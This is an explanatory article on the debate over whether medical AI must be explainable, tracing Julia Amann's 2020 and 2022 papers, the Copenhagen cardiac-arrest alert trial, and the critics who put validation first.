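# Julia Amann and the Debate over Whether Medical AI Must Be Explainable

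## What is explainability, and why did Amann call it necessary in 2020?

In medical artificial intelligence (AI), explainability means information about how a system arrives at its outputs, beyond figures on how often they are right. Whether software that advises doctors must supply this information is one of the most heavily debated questions about AI in healthcare. Julia Amann, a health-ethics researcher, was first author of two papers that gave different answers. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) called explainability a necessary requirement in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Amann, Vetter and a different group of colleagues (2022) argued in *To explain or not to explain?* that the need depends on the system.

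At the time, Amann worked in the Health Ethics and Policy Lab at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. Much of her research there concerned AI in stroke care. She continued this work with Vayena and other colleagues in a qualitative study, *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (2023). By then she also had a post at the Careum Foundation in Zurich.

### How a model can account for a prediction

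A clinical decision support system is software that gives a health worker a prediction or recommendation about a patient but leaves the decision to the health worker. Older systems compare the patient's characteristics with stored medical knowledge. AI-based systems use a model trained on data from earlier patients.

Some of these models are interpretable, which means a person can follow their computations directly. Examples are a short decision tree and a regression that multiplies a handful of inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results, which a doctor could do by hand. A deep neural network is a black-box model, because its computations are too complex for anyone to follow. For example, the network that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used to read chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers.

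Developers who want explainability can build an interpretable model from the start, or they can keep a black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's output, produced by a separate method that approximates the model. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance by ranking its inputs by importance across all patients, while a local explanation describes a single prediction.

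Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a widely used method for local explanations, SHAP. It writes each prediction as a baseline, the average prediction when none of the patient's details are known, plus one contribution from each input:

prediction = baseline + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

In an invented example, a black-box model predicts the five-year risk of stroke from age, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and its average prediction is 4%. For a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke) and well-controlled blood pressure, it predicts 13%. SHAP divides the difference of nine percentage points among the three inputs. It starts at the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step.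 The order matters because, in this model, old age and atrial fibrillation together raise the predicted risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP therefore averages each input's contribution over all six possible orders, and age comes before heart rhythm in half of them.

| Invented example, in percentage points | Age 78 | Atrial fibrillation | Controlled blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
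| Age revealed before heart rhythm | +3 | +8 | −2 |
| Heart rhythm revealed before age | +7 | +4 | −2 |
| SHAP contribution (average) | +5 | +6 | −2 |

The numbers add up exactly: 4 + 5 + 6 − 2 = 13. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive way of dividing a prediction among its inputs meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must receive nothing, and an input whose effect grows when developers change the model must not lose credit.

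The SHAP values add up exactly, but they leave out a good deal. The +6 for atrial fibrillation does not show that it counts for 4 points or 8 depending on which inputs the model already has. Exact SHAP values are also hard to compute, so programs estimate them, often by treating the inputs as independent of one another, even though age and heart rhythm are related. The values also describe the model rather than the body, so a contribution of −2 for controlled blood pressure does not mean that treating another patient's blood pressure would lower her risk by two points. Lundberg and Lee openly define an explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original.

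### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this gap between model and explanation rules out post-hoc methods for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that an explanation matching the black box in every case would make the black box superfluous, since people could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its user cannot tell which. One that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misleads in the other 10%.

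That figure does not apply directly to SHAP, whose contributions always add up to the prediction they explain. But SHAP is still open to Rudin's other complaint, that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model gets them. Her example is software that predicts reoffending. Such models mostly use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the software never applies.

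She is just as critical of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A map can show which parts of an image a network uses without showing how it uses them. In one demonstration, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially identical on the same photograph of a dog.

Developers put up with these defects because they expect black boxes to be more accurate. Rudin says it is a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved far more when the results could be understood and used to correct the data. A three-rule model built on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well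 as COMPAS, a commercial product that needs more than 130 factors. She concedes that deep learning has brought major gains for images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. Her strongest claim is that she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. That claim rests on her own experience in several fields, and it applies more strongly to a stroke calculator with three inputs than to a system that reads scans.

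### The 2020 paper and the X-ray shortcut

Amann wrote the 2020 paper with Alessandro Blasimme and Effy Vayena, also of ETH Zurich, and with Dietmar Frey and Vince Madai of the Charité hospital in Berlin. Amann and colleagues had European Union funding through PRECISE4Q, a stroke research project. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and contains no new data. They read the literature from technological, legal, medical and patient perspectives, and then tested the result against four principles of medical ethics. (On the law, they found the American and European rules of the day vague.)

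Amann and colleagues agree with Rudin that explanations from an inherently explainable model are more accurate than any approximation can be. But such models are usually traditional ones, such as linear or logistic regression, which they judge inferior to neural networks for many uses. They note that Rudin denies a trade-off between explainability and performance, but reply that higher performance from modern methods "cannot be ruled out" for some applications. They conclude that some approximate explanations probably have value. They give little argument for this, and they admit that researchers had made only exploratory attempts to measure which explanation methods are better.

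They see a clear use for explanations during development, when a model may score well for a bad reason. A well-known classifier, for example, told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Their medical example is an X-ray model from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They say it identified high-risk patients very well at the hospital, but its performance "plummeted" elsewhere because it had learned to recognise the machine used to image high-risk intensive-care patients rather than anything about the patients themselves.

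The study they cite for this had a less clear-cut result. Zech and colleagues trained networks to screen for pneumonia, using 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health and a group of Indiana hospitals. They scored each network by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above one without it, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A network trained on the first two sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. That is a serious drop, but the network still did far better than chance on images from hospitals it had not trained on, so it had not learned to recognize only the X-ray machine.

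The shortcut worked because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861. Separate networks identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images from either source, and the department for every Mount Sinai image tested. When Zech and colleagues set equal disease rates at both hospitals, the scores inside and outside the training hospitals were nearly the same, 0.739 and 0.732. When they drew almost all the pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai, the inside score rose to 0.899 and the outside score fell to 0.641. They mention intensive care only as a hypothetical example of the same problem.

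How the problem was found matters more for Amann's argument than these slips in the retelling. She and her colleagues say that explanation methods let developers catch such errors before clinical validation, the testing of a system on patients. In the X-ray study, testing on another hospital's images exposed the loss of accuracy. The researchers discovered the differences between departments, such as inverted colours in the emergency department's stored images, only when they looked through the images themselves. Heatmaps, a form of saliency map, did help by highlighting a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But most regions of an image were enough to identify its hospital, and Zech and colleagues describe heatmaps as inexact. The case therefore supports the claim that models take shortcuts more strongly than the claim that explanations find them early.

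### Why a validated system would still need reasons

Amann and colleagues compare AI systems with the laboratory tests doctors already rely on. Specialists know which chemical reactions make a blood test work, but they cannot explain why a particular sample gave the value it did. AI-based decision support can also explain individual results. Amann and her colleagues call a general account of which inputs matter first-level explainability (the global explanation described above) and an account of an individual prediction second-level explainability (the local explanation). They accept that a global explanation might be enough for some uses, depending on the risk, but say that others will regularly require a local one to protect patients.

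If medicine accepts a blood test without an explanation of the individual result, a general requirement that AI be explainable needs further justification. Amann and her colleagues base theirs on error. Clinical validation measures how often a system is wrong across many patients, but even a fully validated system still makes errors. Some are random, caused by noise and recording mistakes in medical data. Others are systematic and arise when the training data do not represent the patients now being treated. Developers can reduce this bias with more varied data, but will rarely remove it completely.

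A doctor who knows that a system is wrong 5% of the time also doesn't know whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her. If she disagrees with the system, she can't work out from a probability alone which of them is mistaken, but an explanation gives her something to check. Suppose the invented stroke model also used the name of the referring clinic, and an explanation showed that most of a patient's high score came from it. The doctor would have reason to disregard the score and report the fault to the developer. If the explanation showed medically sensible factors that she had overlooked, she would have reason to reconsider her own view.

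Amann and colleagues concede that explanations will help mostly with systematic errors. Random errors are much harder to spot. If the doctor agrees with a randomly wrong output, the error will probably go unnoticed, and if she disagrees, the explanation may show nothing odd.

It also assumes that the explanation is accurate. If a post-hoc method misdescribes the model, the doctor checks reasons that the model never used, which is Rudin's objection in a clinical setting. Even an accurate SHAP value shows the doctor only that atrial fibrillation added six points. She can confirm that the patient has the condition, but she cannot tell from the number whether six points is the right amount.

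The last assumption is that doctors can use the explanation to reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. This needs to be tested in experiments, and the 2020 paper offers none. Amann and her colleagues note that physicians will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they disagree with a system. They count this against systems that give only an output, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that doctors will study the explanations. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper from September 2026, similarly describes explanations as useful provided they fit the clinician's reasoning and add no unnecessary mental burden.

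### Patients and the four principles

The 2020 paper bases its argument about patients on shared decision-making, in which the doctor sets out the options and their risks and the patient brings her own values and priorities. A doctor who cannot understand a risk estimate cannot explain it to the patient. Amann and colleagues suggest that an explainable system could serve as a personalised conversation aid, showing what contributed to the patient's risk and simulating the effect of a treatment or a change in lifestyle. They add that patients would depend on the doctor to understand the explanation and convey it correctly. A method like SHAP cannot simulate the effects of treatment or lifestyle changes, because it only describes how a model uses its inputs.

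The ethical assessment uses the principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, a standard framework in medical ethics. Under autonomy, the patient's right to decide, Amann and colleagues worry about informed consent. A patient who learns afterwards that a recommendation came from an opaque system may fairly ask for an explanation that her doctor cannot give. They also worry about hidden priorities. A system built to maximise survival may poorly suit a patient who cares more about the relief of suffering, and she needs to understand which variables influence its recommendations to judge whether it suits her. Developers could partly address this second worry by stating what outcome a system is designed to achieve, without explaining any of its predictions.

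Beneficence, the duty to do the best for the patient, again raises the problem of disagreement between doctor and machine. Doctors have to adapt general recommendations to individual patients, and Amann and her colleagues think they can do so only if they understand what the output is based on. Otherwise, doctors may practice defensive medicine, following the machine to avoid blame. Amann and her colleagues find it "hard to imagine" how any black-box application could satisfy this principle.

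Justice requires fair access to the benefits of medicine, without discrimination. This was a practical concern because researchers had recently reported that a medical algorithm discriminated against people of colour. If an explanation lists the features that matter most, developers and clinicians may notice one that points to bias. This depends heavily on the explanation being accurate. In Rudin's reoffending example, the explanation would wrongly indicate that a model used race when it used age and criminal record, and anyone who tried to correct the bias would start with the wrong feature.

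Amann and colleagues invoke non-maleficence, the duty not to harm, against the view that validated performance is enough. The ethicist Alex John London defended that view in 2019, arguing that medicine often relies on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, so an opaque system with proven accuracy is acceptable too. Amann and colleagues grant that doctors often rely on experience alone, but they deny that this excuses anyone from giving an explanation when one is available. They argue that because researchers can now identify at least the main features behind a model's output, developers have a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something weightier overrides it) to reduce opacity. In their view, a developer who neglects this duty knowingly weakens the doctor's ability to catch misclassified patients. This reply to London works only if the available explanations do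 help doctors catch those patients, because otherwise omitting them takes nothing away from the doctor.

The 2020 paper concludes that explainability is an "ethical prerequisite" for AI-based decision support, but its discussion of the law allows an exception where explainability is impossible. Only then, Amann and colleagues write, is performance sufficient. How often the exception applies depends on whether approximate explanations count, and the paper grants that they have some value. Developers can run SHAP on practically any model. If its output counts as an explanation, the exception almost never applies, and a developer can meet the requirement with an approximation of unknown quality. If only a faithful account of the computation counts, as Rudin would insist, then most deep neural networks fall under the exception, and the requirement does not apply to the systems that prompted it.

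## How did a system for emergency calls change her position?

In the 2020 paper, Amann and four co-authors proposed a general requirement without examining any one system in detail. For the 2022 paper, she and 13 co-authors started from one system, software used in Copenhagen that analyses calls to the emergency number 112 and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Amann and her colleagues belonged to the Z-Inspection initiative, whose members assess AI systems against the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Vince Madai was the only one of her 2020 co-authors who also worked on this paper.

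### How the system works

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops beating, so the caller is always a bystander. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from the conversation and talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, according to an earlier assessment of the system, *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), which Amann also co-wrote. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of Copenhagen's emergency calls. Each of the city's roughly 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 a year, and dispatchers recognise about three-quarters of them.

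The Danish company Corti built the system. A neural network transcribes the call, and a second model uses the transcript to estimate how likely a cardiac arrest is. The estimate rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, and rises further if the caller mentions blue lips. Once it passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The developers made the model ignore background noise because an earlier version had mistaken passing buses and scraping chairs for the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest.

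The alert includes no reasons or confidence level. Under the protocol, the dispatcher must ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. She then decides what to do.

### What the two studies found

Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen started the project at Copenhagen's emergency medical services, worked on both studies of the system, and were among Amann's co-authors in 2022. Her group therefore knew the tool first-hand, but its assessment was not independent of the people responsible for the tool.

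The first study, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019), tested the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of which concerned a cardiac arrest. The model's sensitivity, the share of arrests it flagged, was 84.1%, against 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It was also faster, with a median recognition time of 44 seconds against 54. It flagged 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and missed 10 that they had caught. Its specificity, the share of other calls it did not flag, was 97.3%, slightly below the dispatchers' 98.8%.

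Cardiac arrests are so rare among emergency calls that even with a specificity of 97.3%, the system produces far more false alerts than true ones. Readers can calculate the share of alerts that were false from the published figures, both for the recordings and for the live calls in the later trial.

| | Recorded calls, 2014 | Live calls, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 108,607 | 169,049 |
| Cardiac arrests | 918 | 1,110 |
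| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| True alerts (arrests × sensitivity) | 772 | 944 |
| False alerts (other calls × [1 − specificity]) | 2,908 | 4,366 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 21% | 18% |

About four in five alerts were false. When dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 33% of the time in the recordings and 56% of the time in the live calls.

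The live figures come from a randomised trial that Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. For 16 months, whenever the model flagged a call, a computer program randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The researchers analysed the 654 calls in which the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry confirmed an arrest and nobody had already started resuscitation. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

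The trial had little room to find a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it around a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval from the published counts runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better with the alert. Dispatchers did so well because the comparison covered only arrests that the model had flagged. The arrests it misses are mostly hard for people too. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers recognised only 10 of the 146 that the model missed.

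The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and improved on the calls without them. The researchers did not measure survival. They told Zicari and colleagues that this would have taken either several sites or about eight years.

### The system with and without explanations

Amann and colleagues drew on four online workshops, with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants from medicine, computer science and the social sciences. They used the transcripts and the published studies to develop two scenarios, one in which the tool remains a black box and one in which explanations are added. They compared the two on three layers: the technology, the people who use it, and its role in the decision.

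They say that if the tool remains a black box, only excellent performance in high-quality randomised trials can justify its widespread use. Dispatchers have no way to spot a wrong prediction, so the developers would have to show that the system works for every Danish dialect and accent, including those of minorities. If they couldn't, the system should at least detect unfamiliar speech, alert the dispatcher and make no prediction.

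The problem with this strategy is that dispatchers have to trust the system for a trial to show any benefit, but they need the trial's results to have grounds for trust. Amann and her colleagues think this is what went wrong in Copenhagen. They propose preparing a course for dispatchers before the trial and inviting them to criticize it. The course would explain how the system works, what its accuracy figures mean in practice and how to respond to an alert.

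In the scenario with explanations, LIME, a post-hoc method like SHAP, highlights the words that contributed most to the alert. The dispatcher might see that a remark she had dismissed now mattered, or that the alert rested on words she considered unimportant. She would have only seconds to take this in while talking to a frightened caller.

The explanations would also need their own validation, for accuracy and usefulness to dispatchers. Amann and her colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about which methods are best and that no measure can identify in advance the right type of explanation for a given use. Because the model was proprietary, more specialised methods might need the company's cooperation, although LIME works without access to a model's internals.

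### Does an unexplained alert support a decision?

The most original argument in the 2022 paper is that explanations can determine what kind of tool a system is. Amann and colleagues use three categories from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. In an algorithm-based decision, a human decides with support from an AI system. In an algorithm-driven decision, a human still decides, but the system's output leaves little room for choice. An algorithm-determined decision involves no human.

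The Copenhagen tool's designers meant it for algorithm-based decisions, but Amann and her colleagues argue that without well-validated explanations it is closest to algorithm-driven. A dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can follow it or ignore it, but she can't use it to reach an informed judgement. Because the model detects more arrests than dispatchers do, they would probably get the best results by following it in most cases and watching only for glaring errors. Amann and her colleagues suggest that patients might do better if dispatchers were left out of the decision. On this view, developers should first decide what kind of tool the clinic needs, and that choice may settle whether to add explanations.

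The trial gives some support to the argument that dispatchers should follow the system's alerts. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised, but this would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%.

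But instead of simply following or ignoring an alert, dispatchers can ask again about consciousness and breathing, as the protocol already prescribes. A smoke alarm gives no explanation either, yet it helps people who can go and look for a fire. Blomberg and colleagues had intended the alerts to prompt this kind of check. Among the arrests that the model flagged in the 2014 recordings, the odds that the dispatcher recognised the arrest were nearly four times as high if she had asked about consciousness, and about twice as high if she had asked about breathing. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an unexplained alert could help dispatchers decide by prompting them to ask the right question.

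Amann and her colleagues' argument is stronger when the user cannot check the output so quickly. A doctor who receives a five-year stroke risk cannot ask a question that would show whether the figure is right. How much a system influences a decision therefore depends on what else the user can find out, as well as on whether the system explains its output.

It is also unclear how much a dispatcher would learn from seeing words highlighted from a call she has just heard. The highlights might help most when the system gets the words wrong. Zicari and colleagues report that it processed calls in other languages as if they were in Danish. If it highlighted words that nobody had spoken, the dispatcher would know she could disregard the alert. However, explanations attached to alerts would not help with the 15% of arrests that the model failed to flag.

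### Why the alerts made so little difference

Amann and colleagues write that dispatchers in the trial rarely acted adequately on the alerts. They suggest a lack of trust as a possible cause, and attribute it to the many false alarms and the missing explanations. Dispatchers recognised all but 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert, so the published results do not show that they dismissed most of the true alerts. They recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared and, when the alert was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. This small difference is better evidence that the alerts had little influence.

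Zicari and colleagues had listed more possible causes, all hypotheses that still needed checking. Dispatchers may have seen the tool as a way to expose their mistakes rather than a chance to learn. They had also helped to design the alert, and their involvement may have made it too easy to overlook. A sound might have conveyed more urgency. Frequent false alarms may also have led to alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings that are usually wrong.

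Explanations would address only some of these causes. If false alarms were the main problem, the direct remedy would be a model with higher specificity. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 97.4% to about 99.4%, close to the 99.6% that dispatchers achieved in the trial. Blomberg and colleagues recommended improving both specificity and the interaction between people and the system, and wrote that they should have given dispatchers more training.

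Neither study included an alert with an explanation, so the claim that explanations would have helped is still untested. A fair test would compare calls with no alert, calls with a plain alert and calls with an explained alert. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* also uses the Copenhagen tool as its example of a system without explanations. Commercial systems of this kind are "still investigational", according to the review *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine*. Copenhagen nevertheless put its tool into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's disappointing results appeared.

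### From a requirement to a case-by-case judgement

From this case Amann and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to settle the need for explainability at a theoretical level. Developers and assessors have to judge each system separately, and the answer depends on:

- whether explanations are technically feasible
- how well researchers have validated them
- the setting, including how quickly users must decide
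- the system's intended role in the decision
- who its main users are.

Dispatchers, for example, usually don't have to justify their decisions to anyone else during a call, whereas a doctor may need to pass an explanation on to patients and colleagues.

They add that offering explanations does not justify skipping clinical validation. They also caution against "absolute dos or don'ts", meaning both laws that require explainability and rules that ban certain types of algorithm in advance. They would prefer to reform the approval process for medical devices, which they say treats all tools alike and suits those that rarely change. They worry that people use words such as "explainability" and "explicability" loosely. For example, a start-up might add post-hoc explanations to satisfy a vague principle, and regulators might later demand interpretable models. They propose an international workshop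 to agree on definitions.

In 2020, explainability was an "ethical prerequisite" for AI-based decision support, except where it was impossible. In 2022, feasibility became one of several considerations, and even a feasible explanation had to be accurate and useful to matter much. This largely resolves the problem that approximate explanations had posed for the 2020 requirement. LIME could produce some sort of explanation for the Copenhagen tool, so the 2020 rule would seem to require one. The 2022 approach gives the developer the option of omitting one, provided that strong trials support the system and everyone accepts that it will largely determine the decision.

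Amann and colleagues keep much of their earlier view. In 2020 they described a doctor who could not resolve a disagreement with a machine, and they now describe a dispatcher with a similar problem, which they call an "epistemic gap". They still hold that nobody could reasonably object to adding explanations to a black box if developers had sound, validated ones that users could easily understand. They also say that some unexplained systems do not truly support decisions, so part of the old requirement remains by definition. A developer who wants to call such a tool decision support still needs explanations, but may now build a different kind of tool.

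Amann and her co-authors never describe this as a change of mind. In their review of the debate, they attribute the idea of a normative requirement to "some authors" and cite the 2020 paper. Since most of the co-authors were new, the difference between the papers may reflect the change of group as much as any change in Amann's own view.

### What stroke patients and clinicians said

The interviews for the stroke study that Amann published in 2023 took place between September 2019 and February 2020, so participants were not reacting to either paper. Amann and colleagues analysed the views of 34 people in Germany and Switzerland: 14 stroke survivors, 6 relatives and 14 health professionals, half of them physicians. The interviews lasted 40 minutes on average and included a short description of how a decision support system might be used for a fictional patient. The researchers recruited through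 their own networks, professional bodies and patient associations, and they warn that the volunteers may have been unusually comfortable with technology. No participant mentioned direct experience of medical AI.

Participants were divided on explanations. Some thought health professionals needed at least a basic understanding of a system to keep patients safe. Others pointed out that medicine already uses black boxes. One clinician relied on a monitoring program without being able to verify its output, and still accepted full responsibility for any error.

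Participants also disagreed about what to tell patients. Some saw a moral duty to disclose the use of AI, as with the side effects of a drug. Others feared that the information would confuse or overwhelm people, especially in an emergency, and one stroke survivor called the demand for complete information "a bit stupid" because trust mattered more. A clinician who favoured disclosure wanted patients to know roughly how the system had produced a prediction, how many patients' data it was based on, how reliable it was and what errors were possible. A developer could supply most of this without explaining any individual prediction, because it concerns the system's data and performance.

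The interviewees imagined AI in very different roles, from administrative assistant to adviser to fully autonomous system. Amann and colleagues argue that ethical and legal questions, including explainability, may differ with the type of system, and that the debate has focused too narrowly on diagnosis from images. All four of Amann's co-authors on the 2020 paper also co-wrote this study. The group cites that paper as part of the debate on whether explainable AI is important or even possible, but does not say whether it still regards explainability as an ethical prerequisite.

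## Why do critics put validation first, and does the evidence support them?

Some of the people Amann interviewed pointed out that medicine already uses black boxes. In a 2021 *Lancet Digital Health* article on the "false hope" of current explanation methods, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam used the same point to argue against requiring explanations. They said doctors should rely on rigorous validation instead.

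### The argument for validation

Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that explanations can help developers build fair and reliable systems, according to Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. They object to using explanations to justify a decision about one patient. According to an MIT News summary, current methods can describe in broad terms how a system works, but their explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or superficial.

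Holm uses a heatmap of a lung image to illustrate the problem. As Rudin had complained, such a map does not show how the model uses the highlighted area, so the doctor has to fill this "interpretability gap" herself. People tend to confirm what they already believe, so she will probably assume that the model responded to the features she finds important. If she sees a shadow in the highlighted area, she may take the map as confirmation, even if the model responded to a tube lying across it.

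Explanations also have no known error rate. In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022) quotes Ghassemi and her colleagues as saying that researchers rarely test how well explanations perform. Most existing tests use rough measures instead of scoring explanations from a human point of view. The explanations a hospital adds to a validated model may therefore be unvalidated themselves.

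Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather test systems on as many different populations as possible. They say developers should show that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately. They compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective, even though scientists have competing theories of how it works.

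Babic, Gerke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They warned of "ersatz understanding", in which a doctor reads a plausible reason and wrongly believes she understands the model better. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* describes two further objections. Changing a few pixels can produce a different explanation for practically the same image. Explanations also do little for accountability, because a medical system may contain several black boxes, and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

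Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how well a device performs when its intended users use it, and to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. They make an exception for rationing. If a hospital had more kidney patients than dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model to choose who gets treated, even if it were less accurate, to keep the procedure fair.

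Sara Gerke, the second author, also co-wrote Amann's 2022 paper, as did Holm, who later defended explanations. That mix of views may partly explain why the paper leaves the general question open.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy" in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They say thorough evaluation should be the default, and developers can consider explanations separately. They also think comparing medical AI with drugs is misguided, because the users of a complex tool need to know enough about it to control its failures, which is why only specialists operate X-ray machines. They add that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins.

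The critics can accept much of this, since they already accept explanations as a development tool. The dispute is about whether a validated system also needs explanations at the bedside. Holm thinks it does when doctor and patient decide together, and borrows an example in which a validated system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The doctor can tell her how accurate the system is, but not why this operation is likely to work better than the alternatives. But a post-hoc explanation might not help, since Cinà and colleagues concede that such methods generally provide no evidence about the effects of treatment.

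### Pixels, records and words

Cinà and colleagues also reply that the objection about individual patients applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing, so when a map highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot know whether the model recognised a kidney. Each entry in a health record has a clear meaning, so if an explanation singles out a patient's body mass index and blood glucose, the doctor may be able to judge whether the output is sensible. She may also notice that the model treated as harmless a laboratory result that worries her.

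This only narrows the gap, because the doctor still cannot tell whether the model gave the glucose value the right weight. The same is true of the six points for atrial fibrillation in the invented stroke example.

Highlighted words from an emergency call are easier to interpret than highlighted pixels but harder than highlighted laboratory values. If the Copenhagen system highlighted "blue lips", the dispatcher would understand the phrase at once and could ask the caller about it. But the meaning of a word depends heavily on the words around it. If the system highlighted "breathing", the caller might have said that the patient was breathing, had stopped breathing or was breathing strangely, and the highlight would not show which of these the model had picked up.

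The dispatcher would naturally assume that the model had understood the sentence as she did, a habit Ghassemi and her colleagues warn about. Amann and colleagues come close to making the same assumption. They expect dispatchers to find explanations easy to assess because, they say, the neural network and the dispatcher "ultimately apply a similar process" to reach a decision, but they offer no evidence of this similarity.

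Cinà's reply applies to phone calls only because the Copenhagen system first turns speech into text. If a model worked directly on sound, an explanation might highlight stretches of the recording, which are more like pixels than words. The review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* discusses how the way audio is represented affects interpretability.

### Can saliency maps reveal a model's errors?

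The most direct test of the critics' claim about images used chest X-rays. In 2022, researchers from Harvard, Stanford and New York University compared seven saliency methods across ten conditions, Harvard Medical School reported. Radiologists outlined each finding, and three other radiologists marked the same findings to set a human standard, according to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025). A saliency map scored a hit if its most important point lay inside the outline. The maps did worse than these three radiologists.

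A map that marks the wrong place might still be useful if doctors could use it to tell that the output was wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this with two networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The 25,554 test images came from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On the benchmark findings from Stanford, the better network's maps marked the correct location 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Between 47% and 66% of the findings flagged by the networks were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

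Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They scored this measure by how likely it was to rank a correct flag above a false one, with 0.5 equal to chance. At the training hospital, the better network's maps scored 0.484, while its confidence in each output scored 0.646. Adding the maps to a detector that already used confidence improved its score by no more than 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse for this network. More concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

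Confidence was also better than map concentration at filtering out false flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%.

The measure is crude because it checks only whether a map highlights the chest, while a radiologist can see whether it highlights the right part of a lung. The study is therefore stronger evidence against an automatic check than against a skilled reader. It also suggests a simpler safeguard, confidence estimates, which Amann and colleagues mention alongside explanations as protection against errors.

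The experiment also supports the demand for validation at new sites. At Stanford, the better network's sensitivity for oedema (excess fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. It still ranked patients well, but the threshold for flagging oedema no longer suited the images. The researchers could measure this only because they had radiologists' diagnoses from Stanford. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a similar failure in a sepsis model already in clinical use, which scored only 0.63 in an independent test, where guessing would score 0.5.

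Sánchez also describes the kind of trial the critics want. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammogram reading or reading with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. This result holds regardless of how well the radiologists understood the system, although the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

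### How clinicians perform with explanations

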